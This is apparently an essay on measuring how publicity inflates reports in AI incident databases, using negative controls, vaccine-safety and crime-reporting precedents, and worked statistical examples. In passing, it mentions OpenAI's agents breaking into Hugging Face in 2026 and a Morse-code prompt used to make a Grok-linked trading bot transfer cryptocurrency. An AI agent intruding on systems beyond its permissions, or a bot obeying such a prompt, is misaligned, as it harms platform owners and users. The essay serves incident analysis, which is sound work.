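The analyst also needs a date for the failure, to separate the counts before it from the counts after. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but the OECD monitor has an entry about the break-in dated 4 September. The boundary could move by weeks depending on whether the analyst uses the date of the event, its disclosure or the peak of the coverage.

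For measuring reporting inflation, the date of disclosure is usually the best dividing line between the earlier and later periods, because publicity cannot affect reporting before the public knows about the failure. The peak of coverage is a poor choice because reporting has already increased by then, which puts part of the increase in the earlier period. If the failure began well before its disclosure, for example with a faulty update that nobody noticed for a month, harm may already have been higher during that month while reporting was still normal. It is safer to leave those weeks out of both periods. The publicised failure itself should also be left out of the counts, since the aim is to measure changes in reports of other events.

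Both periods must have the same number of days. Three-month periods can differ in length, since February to April has 89 days in most years and May to July has 92. Counting incidents over the 90 days before the disclosure and the 90 days after it avoids this problem. If a category depends on the season, as election deepfakes do, it also helps to look at the same dates a year earlier.

Longer periods contain more incidents but leave more time for the amount of use to change or another scandal to break. Short periods produce very small counts in the AI Incident Database. Atherton's 148 incidents for May to July 2026 include 27 scams, 18 cases involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and only 11 in which chatbots allegedly contributed to self-harm, violence or similar dangers. If the expected count is 11, anything from about 5 to 18 could occur by chance. The analyst should choose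 the length of the period before looking at the counts, then repeat the calculation with a shorter and a longer one. The estimate is unreliable if it changes a great deal.

### What can distort the comparison

Counts for past months keep growing as editors add late entries. In early 2026, for example, editors added entries on manipulated videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024 to the AI Incident Database (2026). When an analyst downloads the data, the earlier of two periods has had more time to gain late entries, so the growth between them looks too small. One remedy is to take each count from a snapshot saved on the last day of its period. This misses some late entries but gives both periods the same amount of time. The OECD monitor offers no bulk download, so using it this way requires an analyst to save copies as the months pass.

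**Backlogs and special searches.** Atherton writes that some clusters in the May to July batch reflect what the editors chose to research. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents in his category of political influence concern Kosovo. An analyst who used political deepfakes as a control might mistake the results of this search for a general rise in reporting. Backlogs lower the counts instead. The same batch omits several late July events involving AI agents because the editors had not processed them by the cutoff.

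A few submitters can affect the whole database. In the May 2024 data that Agarwal and Nene examined, Atherton alone had submitted 23% of the incidents. A useful check is to compare the submitters in the two periods and repeat the calculation without the most active one.

**Duplicates.** The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the organisation warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A story that stays in the news for weeks can therefore produce several entries, so the number of duplicates grows with publicity. In October 2026, security flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP appeared as an incident on one day and as a hazard on the next. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching OECD entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.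 The software can also merge unrelated events, as in its September entry about the Hugging Face break-in, which also covers a separate copyright lawsuit.

In November 2024, the OECD replaced its incident monitor's older machine-learning method with language models, and has been relabelling earlier entries since then. The labels seem to have changed again in 2026. In May, the monitor listed as an incident a Brazilian system that had reduced motorcycle accidents. By September, a separate class called "beneficial use" appeared in the explanations attached to entries, although it is not in the published methodology. Analysts can correct some of these labelling errors by applying one set of rules to all the entries, but they cannot recover events that the software rejected.

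The monitor's totals also show how much such revisions could affect a comparison. The total was 15,346 when the newest entry was from 22 May 2026, 17,629 on 14 September, 17,048 on 16 September and 18,579 on 22 October. The OECD does not explain why the total fell by 581 in two days, but it may have merged duplicates or removed entries that no longer met its criteria. Estimates of the growth in daily entries based on these totals would differ greatly depending on which September figure was used.

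| September total used | Entries per day since 22 May | Entries per day until 22 October | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17,629 (14 September) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| 17,048 (16 September) | 14.5 | 42.5 | 2.9 |

An analyst should count individual entries by date rather than subtract one total from another, and should use only copies that the software labelled in the same way. The monitor can also show incidents as a percentage of all AI news events, but this percentage, like the reporting odds ratio, does not reveal a general rise in reporting.

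A reporting law that takes effect during one of the periods can raise the reporting probability for the harms it covers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and their obligations began in August 2025. It also requires these reports from providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for those systems, so an analyst should check which date applies.

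These laws have probably had little direct effect on public databases, because companies report to the authorities and none of the laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. But a company that has to tell a regulator about a security breach may decide to announce it publicly too. That would raise the reporting probability for security breaches but not for, say, invented legal citations.

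Criminal laws can have a similar effect. Atherton's list includes two cases under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The accused might have published the images even if the law had not existed, but the prosecutions brought the incidents into the news.

### Counts around the Grok scandal

The AI Incident Database has real counts from before and after one failure with a known date, the Grok update of late December 2025. Its roundups, including Atherton (2025) and Atherton (February 2026), give the incident numbers that the editors added each quarter. The gap in the numbering gives the count for February to April.

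| Period | New incidents | Per day | Roundup published |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 1.10 | 8 November 2025 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 1.17 | 2 February 2026 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 1.22 | From the numbering |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 1.61 | 11 August 2026 |

The number of new incidents rose only from 101 to 109 around the scandal, which is well within what chance could produce, although the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked in January. The two sources may differ because the editors can process only so many submissions, whereas the OECD's software has no such limit. The counts of 101 and 109 combine all categories and depend on when the editors added each incident, so they cannot rule out a rise in reporting for particular harms.

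The larger increase came later, when the editors added 31% more incidents per day in May to July than in the preceding three months. Most of the added incidents whose dates are known had happened before May, and some were added because an editor had searched for them. If a major AI failure had made headlines at the end of April, this increase could easily have been mistaken for reporting inflation.

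## Choosing harm categories that can serve as controls

A bruised toe can serve as a control in vaccine research because VAERS accepts reports of any health event that follows a dose, whatever caused it. AI incident databases contain no comparable control because their editors include an event only if an AI system played a part in it. This rule excludes any harm that AI cannot cause.

In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. In one of their examples, a company's AI programme exposed employees' data because of conventional access controls. AI was the purpose of the programme, but no AI system caused the leak. The OECD's software makes a similar distinction, with labels that include "unrelated" and "complementary information",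 which covers responses and updates to earlier incidents.

The AI Incident Database records allegations, so it includes some harms that AI did not cause. Paeth and colleagues note that editors may have no way of knowing whether a harm would have happened without the AI. An analyst cannot identify the mistaken entries and use them as controls until someone establishes the true cause.

The analyst therefore has to accept a weaker condition. The control can be a harm that AI causes, as long as the publicised failure cannot have changed how often that harm occurs. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does not make police facial-recognition systems misidentify more people, so wrongful arrests might serve as a control even though AI contributed to each one. This still fits Lipsitch and colleagues' definition if the "treatment" is the failure and not AI in general.

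### Five tests for a candidate

A suitable control would pass five tests:

1. Neither the failure nor its publicity can change how often the harm occurs.
2. Publicity raises the reporting probability by the same factor as for the target harm, the harm whose true change the analyst wants to know.
3. Incidents reach the database by the same route as those of the target harm.
4. People use the products involved about as much in both periods.
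5. There are enough entries to tell a real change from chance.

**No effect on the true frequency.** This condition is harder to guarantee than it looks, because seemingly unrelated products can share a model. In one incident on Atherton's list for May to July 2026, someone reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. A trading bot and a medical advice chatbot have little in common, but if both run on the same model, one faulty update could affect both.

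Publicity can also change behaviour. Gauthier (2025), in *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, studied police records from four US cities before and after October 2017, when #MeToo, a movement against sexual violence, spread worldwide. He estimates that the movement reduced sex crimes by about 28%. Similarly, if one chatbot makes headlines for dangerous advice, competing AI companies may tighten their safeguards within days, so harms from their chatbots are a risky control.

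**Equal added attention.** *Negative controls* calls the assumption of equal bias "restrictive and probably unrealistic" even in medical research. For AI incidents, it also conflicts with the previous test. Dangerous medical advice from competing chatbots would attract nearly the same attention as the target harm, but the scandal may have changed how often they give it. Facial recognition failures pass the previous test because the scandal cannot have changed how often they happen, but a journalist looking for chatbot stories has little reason to investigate police cameras.

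A control category should reach the database by the same route as the harm it is compared with. Judges and opposing lawyers often discover invented citations in court filings by checking them, whereas a chatbot's bad advice may become public only if a family contacts a journalist. A change in what journalists cover would therefore affect reports of these two harms differently.

Incident counts also depend on the editors' rules. Under the current version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026, editors may record a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable event within it as another. This could increase the number of political incidents without affecting the number about medical advice.

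A control category should have steady exposure. If people used a control product 25% more and each use were as safe as before, the analyst would mistake the resulting 25% growth in entries for reporting inflation.

A control category needs enough entries to distinguish a real increase from chance. If a category grows from 5 entries to 10, a split at least that uneven in favour of the later period would occur about 15% of the time even if nothing had changed. The earlier period needs about 23 entries for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level, and about 77 for a 50% increase. These figures assume that incidents occur independently.

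Of Atherton's ten groups for May to July 2026, only scams and political influence had more than 23 entries, and his search of the Kosovo press had inflated the political influence count. The OECD monitor is far more likely to have enough entries for a control category. It listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, although duplicates and hazards inflate that total.

### Fixing the list before counting

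The analyst should choose the controls before seeing how their counts changed. Suppose ten candidate categories each have about 11 entries per period, and neither harm nor reporting has changed. By chance alone, the category that grows most will typically almost double, and the one that shrinks most will fall by nearly half. An analyst who chooses afterwards could pick the category that grew to explain away a rise in the target harm, or the one that shrank to make the rise look worse.

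In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose the 93 controls that include the bruised toe. They first listed conditions about as common and as severe as suspected vaccine side effects, using the share of diagnoses made in hospital as a rough measure of severity. Clinical experts then reviewed the list. The researchers used the same controls for all six groups of vaccines and registered their study protocol publicly.

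An analyst of AI incidents can list categories similar in size and severity to the target harm and ask someone who has not seen the counts to review them. The analyst should then publish a dated document that states each category's definition, the sorting rules, the time periods, and the reason for expecting the failure not to affect that category.

Some of their analyses compare vaccinated people with an earlier period, and changes in how doctors record illnesses can distort such comparisons. In several versions, the researchers therefore dropped any outcome whose overall rate had changed by more than 50%. That precaution would be harmful in a study of AI incidents, because it could discard the controls that reveal reporting inflation. The document should also list the acceptable reasons for dropping a control after seeing the data, such as a change in the editors' rules.

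### Four kinds of control

No one appears to have ranked controls for AI incident databases. The judgements in the table are based on reasoning about how entries get into the databases, and nobody has tested them on AI incidents. By that reasoning, earlier incidents reported late are the strongest control, and they have a close precedent in Gauthier's work on crime.

| Candidate | Failure cannot change its frequency | Equal added attention | Same route | Steady exposure | Enough entries |
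|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms from unrelated AI systems | Usually | Doubtful | Sometimes | Needs checking | Only if combined |
| Rejected submissions | Yes, if AI played no part | Partly | Until the editors decide | Probably | Unknown |
| Events wrongly blamed on AI | Usually | Probably too much | Partly, and editors may remove them | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Earlier incidents reported late | Yes | Closest match | Yes | Mostly | Often too few |

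### Harms from unrelated AI systems

Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error are the most obvious control for a chatbot failure. They are easy to define and a chatbot cannot cause them, but they are rare. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes one from Maryland and one from Florida. The arrests took place in 2021 and 2024, so neither would count under a rule that requires the first article within 30 days of the event.

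Combining several unrelated categories gives larger counts. Adding the 18 incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems and the 5 involving pricing, hiring and other economic harms brings the total to 25. But only 2 of the first 16 incidents involving physical systems have dates between May and July. Atherton also mentions autonomous vehicles among the clusters that partly reflect the editors' own research. And if driverless taxis are covering more miles, exposure is rising too.

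The greater problem is that public attention can increase reporting of one kind of harm without increasing reporting of the control. *The Effects of Social Movements* (Levy and Mattsson, 2019) compared sex crimes with other crimes and found that #MeToo increased reported sex crimes by about 10%. Because the movement gave people no reason to report burglaries, an analyst who used burglaries to measure reporting inflation would have found none, and might have concluded that sex crimes themselves had increased.

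Unrelated AI systems are most useful as controls for detecting a general rise in interest in AI harms. If a scandal mainly makes people look for more cases of the same kind, these controls will underestimate the reporting inflation.

### Submissions that editors reject

Some articles submitted to the AI Incident Database describe events in which AI caused no harm. They are the closest equivalent of VAERS reports of bruised toes, which vaccines don't cause. After a scandal, a person who reads about AI failures every day may submit an ordinary software fault they would once have ignored. The scandal did not make such faults more common, so an increase in these submissions suggests that people have become more willing to report.

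Editors would have to share the rejected submissions, or at least monthly counts with the reasons for rejection. The AI Incident Database's website links to a submission queue, so an analyst might also save a copy each week and see which submissions never become incidents. Some of these would be additional articles about known incidents, and the analyst would need to exclude them.

Not every submission that falls short of an incident is a good control. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its review queue held a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no qualifying harm. At least nine concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, and the editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before recording an incident. The paper proposed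 a separate class for such submissions, called "issues", which the database now uses.

Issues are a poor control because a failure may itself prompt researchers to look for similar weaknesses and commentators to warn of them. There would then be more issues to submit, even if people were no more willing to submit them. A better control is the narrower group of reports about events that happened but that AI did not cause.

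Even this group has two weaknesses. The number of rejections depends on the editors' changing rules, although an analyst can correct for this by applying one version of the rules to submissions from both periods. A change in who submits is harder to correct for. Named contributors, many of them experienced, supply most of the material and probably know what the editors accept. If a scandal attracts newcomers who don't know this, rejected submissions could triple while valid ones grow by only a third. The control would then greatly overestimate reporting inflation.

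### Events wrongly blamed on AI

People sometimes blame AI for an event that turns out to have another cause. If they do so more often after a scandal, they have probably become quicker to suspect AI, since AI caused none of these events before or after the scandal.

The technology outages of November 2026 are a possible example. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the outages drew attention to AI, but that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them or that they were linked. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

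Even here, AI may have played a part. Organisations were racing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs. Without AI, the agency might not have been making those repairs that week. Analysts would have to decide whether this counts as AI involvement, and they could reasonably disagree.

The outages also show why these events are hard to count. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to treat an outage as an AI incident unless it has serious consequences, however many people it affects, so most would never enter the database. If an event is added and later reporting rules out AI, editors may reclassify or remove the entry. They may do the same with a supposed deepfake that turns out to be genuine. An analyst would need old snapshots of the database to find removed entries.

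People have had three more months to find the real cause of events from the earlier period, so the analyst should allow the same number of days for investigation after each event. The underlying events may also come in bursts. If several large outages happen in one week, people have more outages to blame on AI, even if they are no more likely to blame it for any given outage.

Above all, cases of false blame mainly show a change in attribution, the step at which someone connects a harm with AI. If doctors became twice as likely to suspect a chatbot but newspapers had room for only a few more stories, mistaken suspicions would double while published incidents would grow much less. Cases of false blame are therefore more useful for explaining why reporting has changed than for measuring how much it has changed.

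### Earlier incidents reported late

Suppose a man follows a chatbot's medical advice in January and becomes ill. In June, another chatbot's bad advice causes a scandal, and in July a newspaper publishes the first article about the January case. The scandal may have prompted the article, but it cannot have caused the illness. If many more old cases than usual appear after the scandal, reporting has probably changed.

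This is the strongest of the four controls because it largely avoids the conflict between the first two tests. The old cases concern the same kind of harm, and often the same products, journalists and contributors, so they share the headline topic. But they happened before the failure, so neither the failure nor any later prevention by companies can have changed their number.

Gauthier used the same reasoning to separate crime from the reporting of crime. Between 2011 and 2017, police received fewer and fewer reports of sex crimes committed before 2011, as expected when victims gradually come forward and fewer unreported cases remain. After October 2017, these reports rose unusually. #MeToo could not have changed the number of crimes committed before 2011, so the increase indicates that victims had become more willing to report them.

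He then used the delays between crimes and reports to estimate how reporting had changed overall. According to his model, the share of victims who would eventually report a crime rose from 30% in 2011 to more than 70% in 2019. Reported crimes grew by about half over the period, but he estimates that actual crimes fell by about 35%.

These estimates are less certain than the rise in reports of old crimes. The starting figure of 30% is an assumption based on victim surveys, although the trends look similar for any value from 20% to 40%. The main US victim survey also shows the opposite pattern, with more sex crimes and fairly stable reporting after #MeToo. Gauthier considers the survey unreliable for this purpose, partly because it finds fewer than a hundred cases of sexual violence a year.

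Reporting had also been rising for years before #MeToo, and he attributes only about 23% of the decade's increase to the movement. An analyst of AI incidents should therefore count late reports in several periods before the failure, because a single before-and-after comparison would include the existing trend in the failure's estimated effect.

#### Selecting the old cases

With two 90-day periods, a simple rule is to count only incidents whose first article appeared at least 91 days after the harm. Every such incident in the later period must have occurred before the failure was disclosed. The same rule applies to the earlier period, and an upper limit on the delay of, say, two years keeps the cases similar in age.

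The relevant article is the first to connect the harm with AI. One entry on Atherton's list concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which ChatGPT allegedly helped the attacker plan. The shooting was national news immediately, but the analyst needs the date someone first reported the link with ChatGPT.

This list also shows why the submission date is not enough. Of the first 10 incidents in its chatbot group, 8 happened before 2026, compared with 6 of the first 16 in the group for physical systems. Atherton says the editors had been working through older material, including chatbot harms the press had already reported, so the difference does not show that publicity brought old chatbot cases to light.

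#### Delays and small numbers

Late cases may be scarce. In Gauthier's data, about 80% of victims who went to the police did so within a month, and about 90% within a year. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, only two to four of every 20 would become known more than 90 days after the harm. Lawsuits may make long delays more common for some AI harms, but nobody seems to have measured this.

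An analyst who needs 23 such cases in the earlier period will rarely find them in one category of the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor has more entries, but its software may date an event by when the news covered it, so someone would have to read the articles to find out when the harm occurred.

#### A limited stock of old cases

Each old harm that comes to light leaves fewer unreported ones for later. The two examples below use invented figures for a fixed group of old harms over two periods. In both, the chance that an unreported harm comes to light doubles after the failure.

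| | Large stock | Small stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unreported harms at the start | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of being reported, before | 2% | 30% |
| Entries before | 20 | 30 |
| Unreported harms left | 980 | 70 |
| Chance of being reported, after | 4% | 60% |
| Entries after | 39 | 42 |
| Growth in entries | 1.96 | 1.40 |

The growth in entries is very close to the true doubling when the stock of unreported cases is large, but the control misses much of the increase when the stock is small. Most AI harms probably never reach a database, so the stock should usually be large enough, except for rare and conspicuous harms such as deaths that lead to lawsuits. The method also works better soon after the failure than a year later, when publicity may already have led people to report many old cases.

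The 91-day rule reduces this problem because newer harms keep reaching the minimum age, but it lets growth in use affect the number of late entries again. If chatbot harms had been increasing by 10% a quarter for the past two years, the later period would draw on about 10% more old cases, and late entries would rise by about 10% even if reporting did not change.

The alternative is to follow one fixed group, as Gauthier did with crimes from before 2011. Its members age between the two periods, which could make them less likely to be reported. In his data, the chance of a crime being reported dropped steeply during the first year after it happened and then stayed flat. If AI harms follow the same pattern, a fixed group should contain only harms that were more than a year old when the earlier period began.

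#### Old cases and fresh ones

Journalists usually prefer recent events. After a scandal, an editor may publish a story about last week's bad advice but reject a similar one from last year. Reporting would then increase less for old cases than for new ones, so a control made up of old cases would underestimate reporting inflation.

A poorly chosen control can also overstate the increase in reporting. Gauthier estimates that after #MeToo the chance of reporting rose by 10% for crimes less than five years old and by about 300% for older ones. Someone who used the older crimes as a control for recent ones would have wrongly concluded that reporting of recent crimes had quadrupled.

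This is the most serious objection to using old cases, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI. The victims in his study decided whether to go to the police, whereas reports of AI incidents usually also depend on a journalist's choice. Few chatbot harms are more than five years old anyway. Still, the analyst should choose old cases as close in age to the new ones as the 91-day rule allows. If there are enough old cases, the analyst should also compare those from three to twelve months old with those from one to two years old. If reports of the older group grew much faster or slower than reports of the younger group, neither group is a safe guide to new cases.

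### Using more than one control

Since every candidate fails at least one test, the analyst should name a main control in advance and add others likely to be biased in different directions. For a chatbot failure, the main control could be earlier chatbot harms reported late. Harms from unrelated AI systems probably underestimate reporting inflation, and rejected submissions may overestimate it.

*Negative controls* suggests that a range based on weak assumptions can be better than an exact figure based on strong ones. If the estimate of reporting growth is 10% from unrelated systems and 60% from rejected submissions, the analyst could report both and explain why the truth probably lies between them. The range depends on the argument about the direction of each error, so that argument also belongs in the document written before the count.

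## Calculating the inflation factor and the corrected change

The calculation uses the number of entries for the target harm and for the control categories, each counted before and after the failure. The corrected change is the growth of the target entries divided by the growth of the control entries. Most of the work is in estimating how uncertain the result is.

### Deriving the estimator

The split of a count into exposure, harm per unit of exposure and reporting probability applies to both groups of entries. With the first two factors combined into total harm, it gives:

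**growth in target entries = growth in target harm × growth in the target's reporting probability**

**growth in control entries = growth in control harm × growth in the controls' reporting probability**

If people use the control products as much as before and each use is as safe as before, control harm does not grow and its ratio is 1. The control entries then grow only because reporting grows, and their growth is the inflation factor. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the estimator:

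**corrected change = growth in target entries ÷ inflation factor = true change in target harm × unequal-attention ratio**

The unequal-attention ratio is the growth in the target's reporting probability divided by the growth in the controls' reporting probability. When it equals 1, the corrected change is the true change in total harm. The four counts contain no information about this ratio, so the analyst has to argue for its value on other grounds.

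If control harm does grow, the inflation factor is too high and the corrected change is too low by the same factor.

The method is related to difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a control from the change in the outcome of interest. *Negative controls* points out that this approach needs the total bias to be equal in both, though the separate sources of bias may differ. Suppose that after a scandal, journalists cover 50% more of the target harms and people submit 20% more of the resulting stories, while coverage of the controls rises by 20% and submission by 50%. The reporting probability grows 1.8-fold for both (1.5 × 1.2), so the unequal-attention ratio is 1.

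The analyst should divide growth ratios rather than subtract counts because the categories differ in size. If the target rises by 50 entries and a much larger control category rises by 320, subtracting one increase from the other gives a number with no useful meaning.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot's dangerous medical advice makes headlines. An analyst uses other incidents of dangerous chatbot advice as the target harm and combines several unrelated kinds of AI harm into one control. All the numbers in this example are invented.

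| | 90 days before | 90 days after | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target harm | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Controls combined | 40 | 72 | 1.8 |

The calculation has six steps:

1. The inflation factor is 72 / 40 = 1.8.
2. The target entries grow by 70 / 20 = 3.5.
3. The corrected change is 3.5 / 1.8 = 1.94, and its natural logarithm is 0.665.
4. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/70 + 1/40 + 1/72) = √0.1032 = 0.321.
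5. The 95% interval for the logarithm is 0.665 ± 1.96 × 0.321, or 0.035 to 1.295.
6. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 1.04 to 3.65.

Step 4 assumes that incidents happen independently, in which case the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the variance of its logarithm is roughly 1 divided by the count. Because the four counts are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. The formula is unreliable for counts of only a few entries and undefined if any count is zero.

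If the unequal-attention ratio is 1, harm has nearly doubled, although the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to more than a tripling. Without the correction, the analyst would have reported a 3.5-fold increase with an interval of 2.13 to 5.75.

The share of the 50 extra entries that comes from reporting has no single value. The change in reporting alone would have added 16 entries, for a total of 36, and the change in harm alone would have added about 19, for a total of about 39. The other 15 arise because both changed at once, and the analyst could assign them to either cause.

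The 20 target entries in the earlier period account for nearly half of the variance. Even with an unlimited number of control entries, the interval would run from 1.18 to 3.20. Using longer periods would narrow the interval more than adding controls.

The interval is too narrow if incidents cluster, for example because one lawsuit leads to several entries. If clustering makes the variance of each count twice its mean, the standard error grows by a factor of √2 and the interval becomes 0.80 to 4.74, which includes 1, or no change.

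### The same calculation on real vaccine data

In *The use of relative incidence ratios in self-controlled case series studies*, Hawken, Potter and colleagues (2016) divided one ratio by another to remove a bias that affected both. They studied emergency visits and hospital admissions among children in Ontario after their two-month vaccination. Parents and doctors tend to postpone a vaccination when a child is ill, so recently vaccinated children are healthier than usual, which can hide a harmful reaction.

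The children received an older "whole-cell" whooping cough vaccine from 1994 to 1996. From 1998 to 2000 they received a newer "acellular" one that causes fewer reactions.

| Vaccine | Visits in the first 3 days | Visits on days 9 to 18 | Relative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole-cell | 1,323 | 3,663 | 1.08 |
| Acellular | 697 | 3,508 | 0.60 |

Postponements lower the rate in the first days, and the acellular vaccine's figure of 0.60 indicates by how much. Without that comparison, the whole-cell vaccine's 1.08 would suggest that it was almost harmless in that period. The ratio between the two vaccines is 1.82, with a published interval of 1.64 to 2.01. Applying the formula from step 4 to the four counts gives the same interval.

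The correction is right only if postponement was equally common in both periods. Hawken and colleagues had some evidence for this, because visits fell by a very similar amount in the week before vaccination, when neither vaccine could have had an effect. An analyst of AI incidents needs a comparable argument that the scandal increased reporting of the target and the controls equally.

### Why one combined control is overconfident

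The standard error in the invented example allows for chance in the number of control entries. It does not allow for the possibility that publicity affects different kinds of harm differently. Suppose the 40 and 72 control entries come from these four categories, again invented:

| Control category | Before | After | Growth | Log growth | Variance of log growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facial recognition errors | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.099 | 0.133 |
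| Robots and vehicles | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Hiring and pricing systems | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.693 | 0.150 |
| Content moderation | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.183 |
| All four | 40 | 72 | 1.8 | 0.588 | 0.039 |

One category tripled and another did not grow at all, which the combined figure of 1.8 does not show. Using only facial recognition as the control would have given a corrected change of 1.17, while using only robots and vehicles would have given 3.5. Bots and colleagues warn that averaging several controls can even produce an overall estimate of no bias when the individual controls suggest some.

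Part of the variation between the control categories is chance, and any remainder is a real difference in how much their reporting grew. Reporting of the target harm presumably grew by a different amount too, and adding more control entries would not remove that difference.

### Empirical calibration

Schuemie and colleagues include this extra variation in the calculation. In their model, the observed log growth of a category is the sum of a true effect and a systematic error:

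**observed log growth = true log growth + systematic error**

The true log growth of a negative control is zero, so any observed log growth that isn't due to chance is systematic error. The model treats the controls' systematic errors as random draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the target harm's error comes from the same distribution. For AI incidents, the systematic error is the log growth in reporting probability, so μ corresponds to the logarithm of the inflation factor and σ measures how much the growth in reporting differs between categories.

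#### Estimating the spread

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An Augmented Method for Empirical p-value Calibration in Observational Studies*, give formulas for the mean and the spread that need no special software. With the four categories above, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Give each category a weight *w* of 1 divided by its variance. The weights are 7.5, 5.0, 6.7 and 5.5, and they add up to 24.6.
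2. Calculate the weighted average of the log growths, which is 0.563.
3. Square each category's distance from this average, multiply it by the weight and add up the results. The total, *Q*, is 4.64.
4. Subtract the number of controls minus one, which is what chance alone would produce on average. This leaves 4.64 − 3 = 1.64.
5. Divide by Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*, which is 24.6 − 6.3 = 18.3. The result is σ² = 0.09, so the spread σ is 0.3. If step 4 gives a negative number, the spread is zero.

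A spread of 0.3 is realistic by medical standards. OHDSI's manual page *Empirical calibration of p-values* describes a study of whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the stomach and gut. Patients bled about 2.1 times as often while taking it, and the ordinary p-value was so small that the software rounded it to zero. But drugs not believed to cause such bleeding had a typical ratio of 2.2, with a spread of 0.28. Calibrating against these drugs raised the p-value to 0.84, so the sertraline result was typical of a drug with no effect.

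#### Widening the interval

The analyst adds σ² to the sampling variance from the worked example. The standard error becomes √(0.1032 + 0.09) = 0.440, and the 95% interval for the corrected change widens from 1.04–3.65 to 0.82–4.60. The data are then compatible with either a fall in harm or a large increase.

This calculation keeps the combined inflation factor of 1.8 and includes the chance variation in the control counts. Schuemie and colleagues leave that variation out of their formula because they have dozens of controls and can treat μ as known. Using their formula here would give an interval of 0.90 to 4.20, which is too narrow with only four controls. Wang and colleagues' formula for μ weights the categories more equally than pooling the entries does. It would lower the inflation factor to 1.71 and raise the corrected change to 2.04.

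The analyst can also calculate a p-value, the probability of target growth at least this large if harm has not changed:

**p = 1 − Φ((log growth of target − μ) ÷ √(σ² + *s*²))**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s*² is the sampling variance, 0.1032. The fraction is (1.253 − 0.588) / 0.440 = 1.51, so p is 0.065. Without the spread, p would be 0.019.

Schuemie and colleagues print this formula without the "1 −", which would give 0.935 and make strong evidence of an increase look like no evidence. The code OHDSI (2022) publishes for the method calculates the upper tail correctly.

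More data cannot narrow the interval below the minimum width set by the spread. With a spread of 0.3, a corrected change of 1.94 would have an interval of 1.08 to 3.50 even with unlimited entries, and any corrected change between 0.56 and 1.80 would be compatible with no change in harm.

#### Whether the target resembles the controls

The logarithm of the unequal-attention ratio is the target's systematic error minus μ, so empirical calibration treats the ratio as a random number centred on 1. With a spread of 0.3 on the log scale, the ratio lies between 0.56 and 1.80 in 95% of cases.

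Schuemie and colleagues call the assumption that the target's error comes from the same distribution "a leap of faith", but argue that it is a smaller leap than assuming no systematic error at all. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* also acknowledges that nobody knows for certain whether it holds.

*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) makes a sharper criticism, based on simulated data. In one simulation, every control had a strong bias, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the outcomes of interest had hardly any. Calibration failed because it corrected the outcomes for the controls' bias. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues reply in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that real controls vary far more than the simulated ones, so the outcome's bias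 probably lies within their range. They add that a reasonable researcher who found a ratio of 3 for every control would distrust the whole analysis.

Their reply is less reassuring for AI incidents, because after a scandal the headline topic probably attracts the most new reporting. This gives a reason to expect more bias in the target than in the controls, which drug studies often lack. The target's error may then be larger than that of any control. Calibration widens the interval around 1.94 but does not move its centre to allow for this.

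### The test with 93 controls

To find out how large systematic errors are in practice, Schuemie and colleagues looked at how often their 93 negative controls occurred in the 28 days after H1N1 vaccination.

One method of comparison used the rate of each condition in the 28 days after a randomly chosen doctor's visit a year earlier, adjusted for age and sex. The other used the same vaccinated people at other times during the season. The analysis ran monthly for nine months, as a safety agency might run it. The table gives the share of controls for which each method raised a false alarm, which should be about 5%.

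| Correction | Compared with the year before | Compared within the same people |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated testing | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

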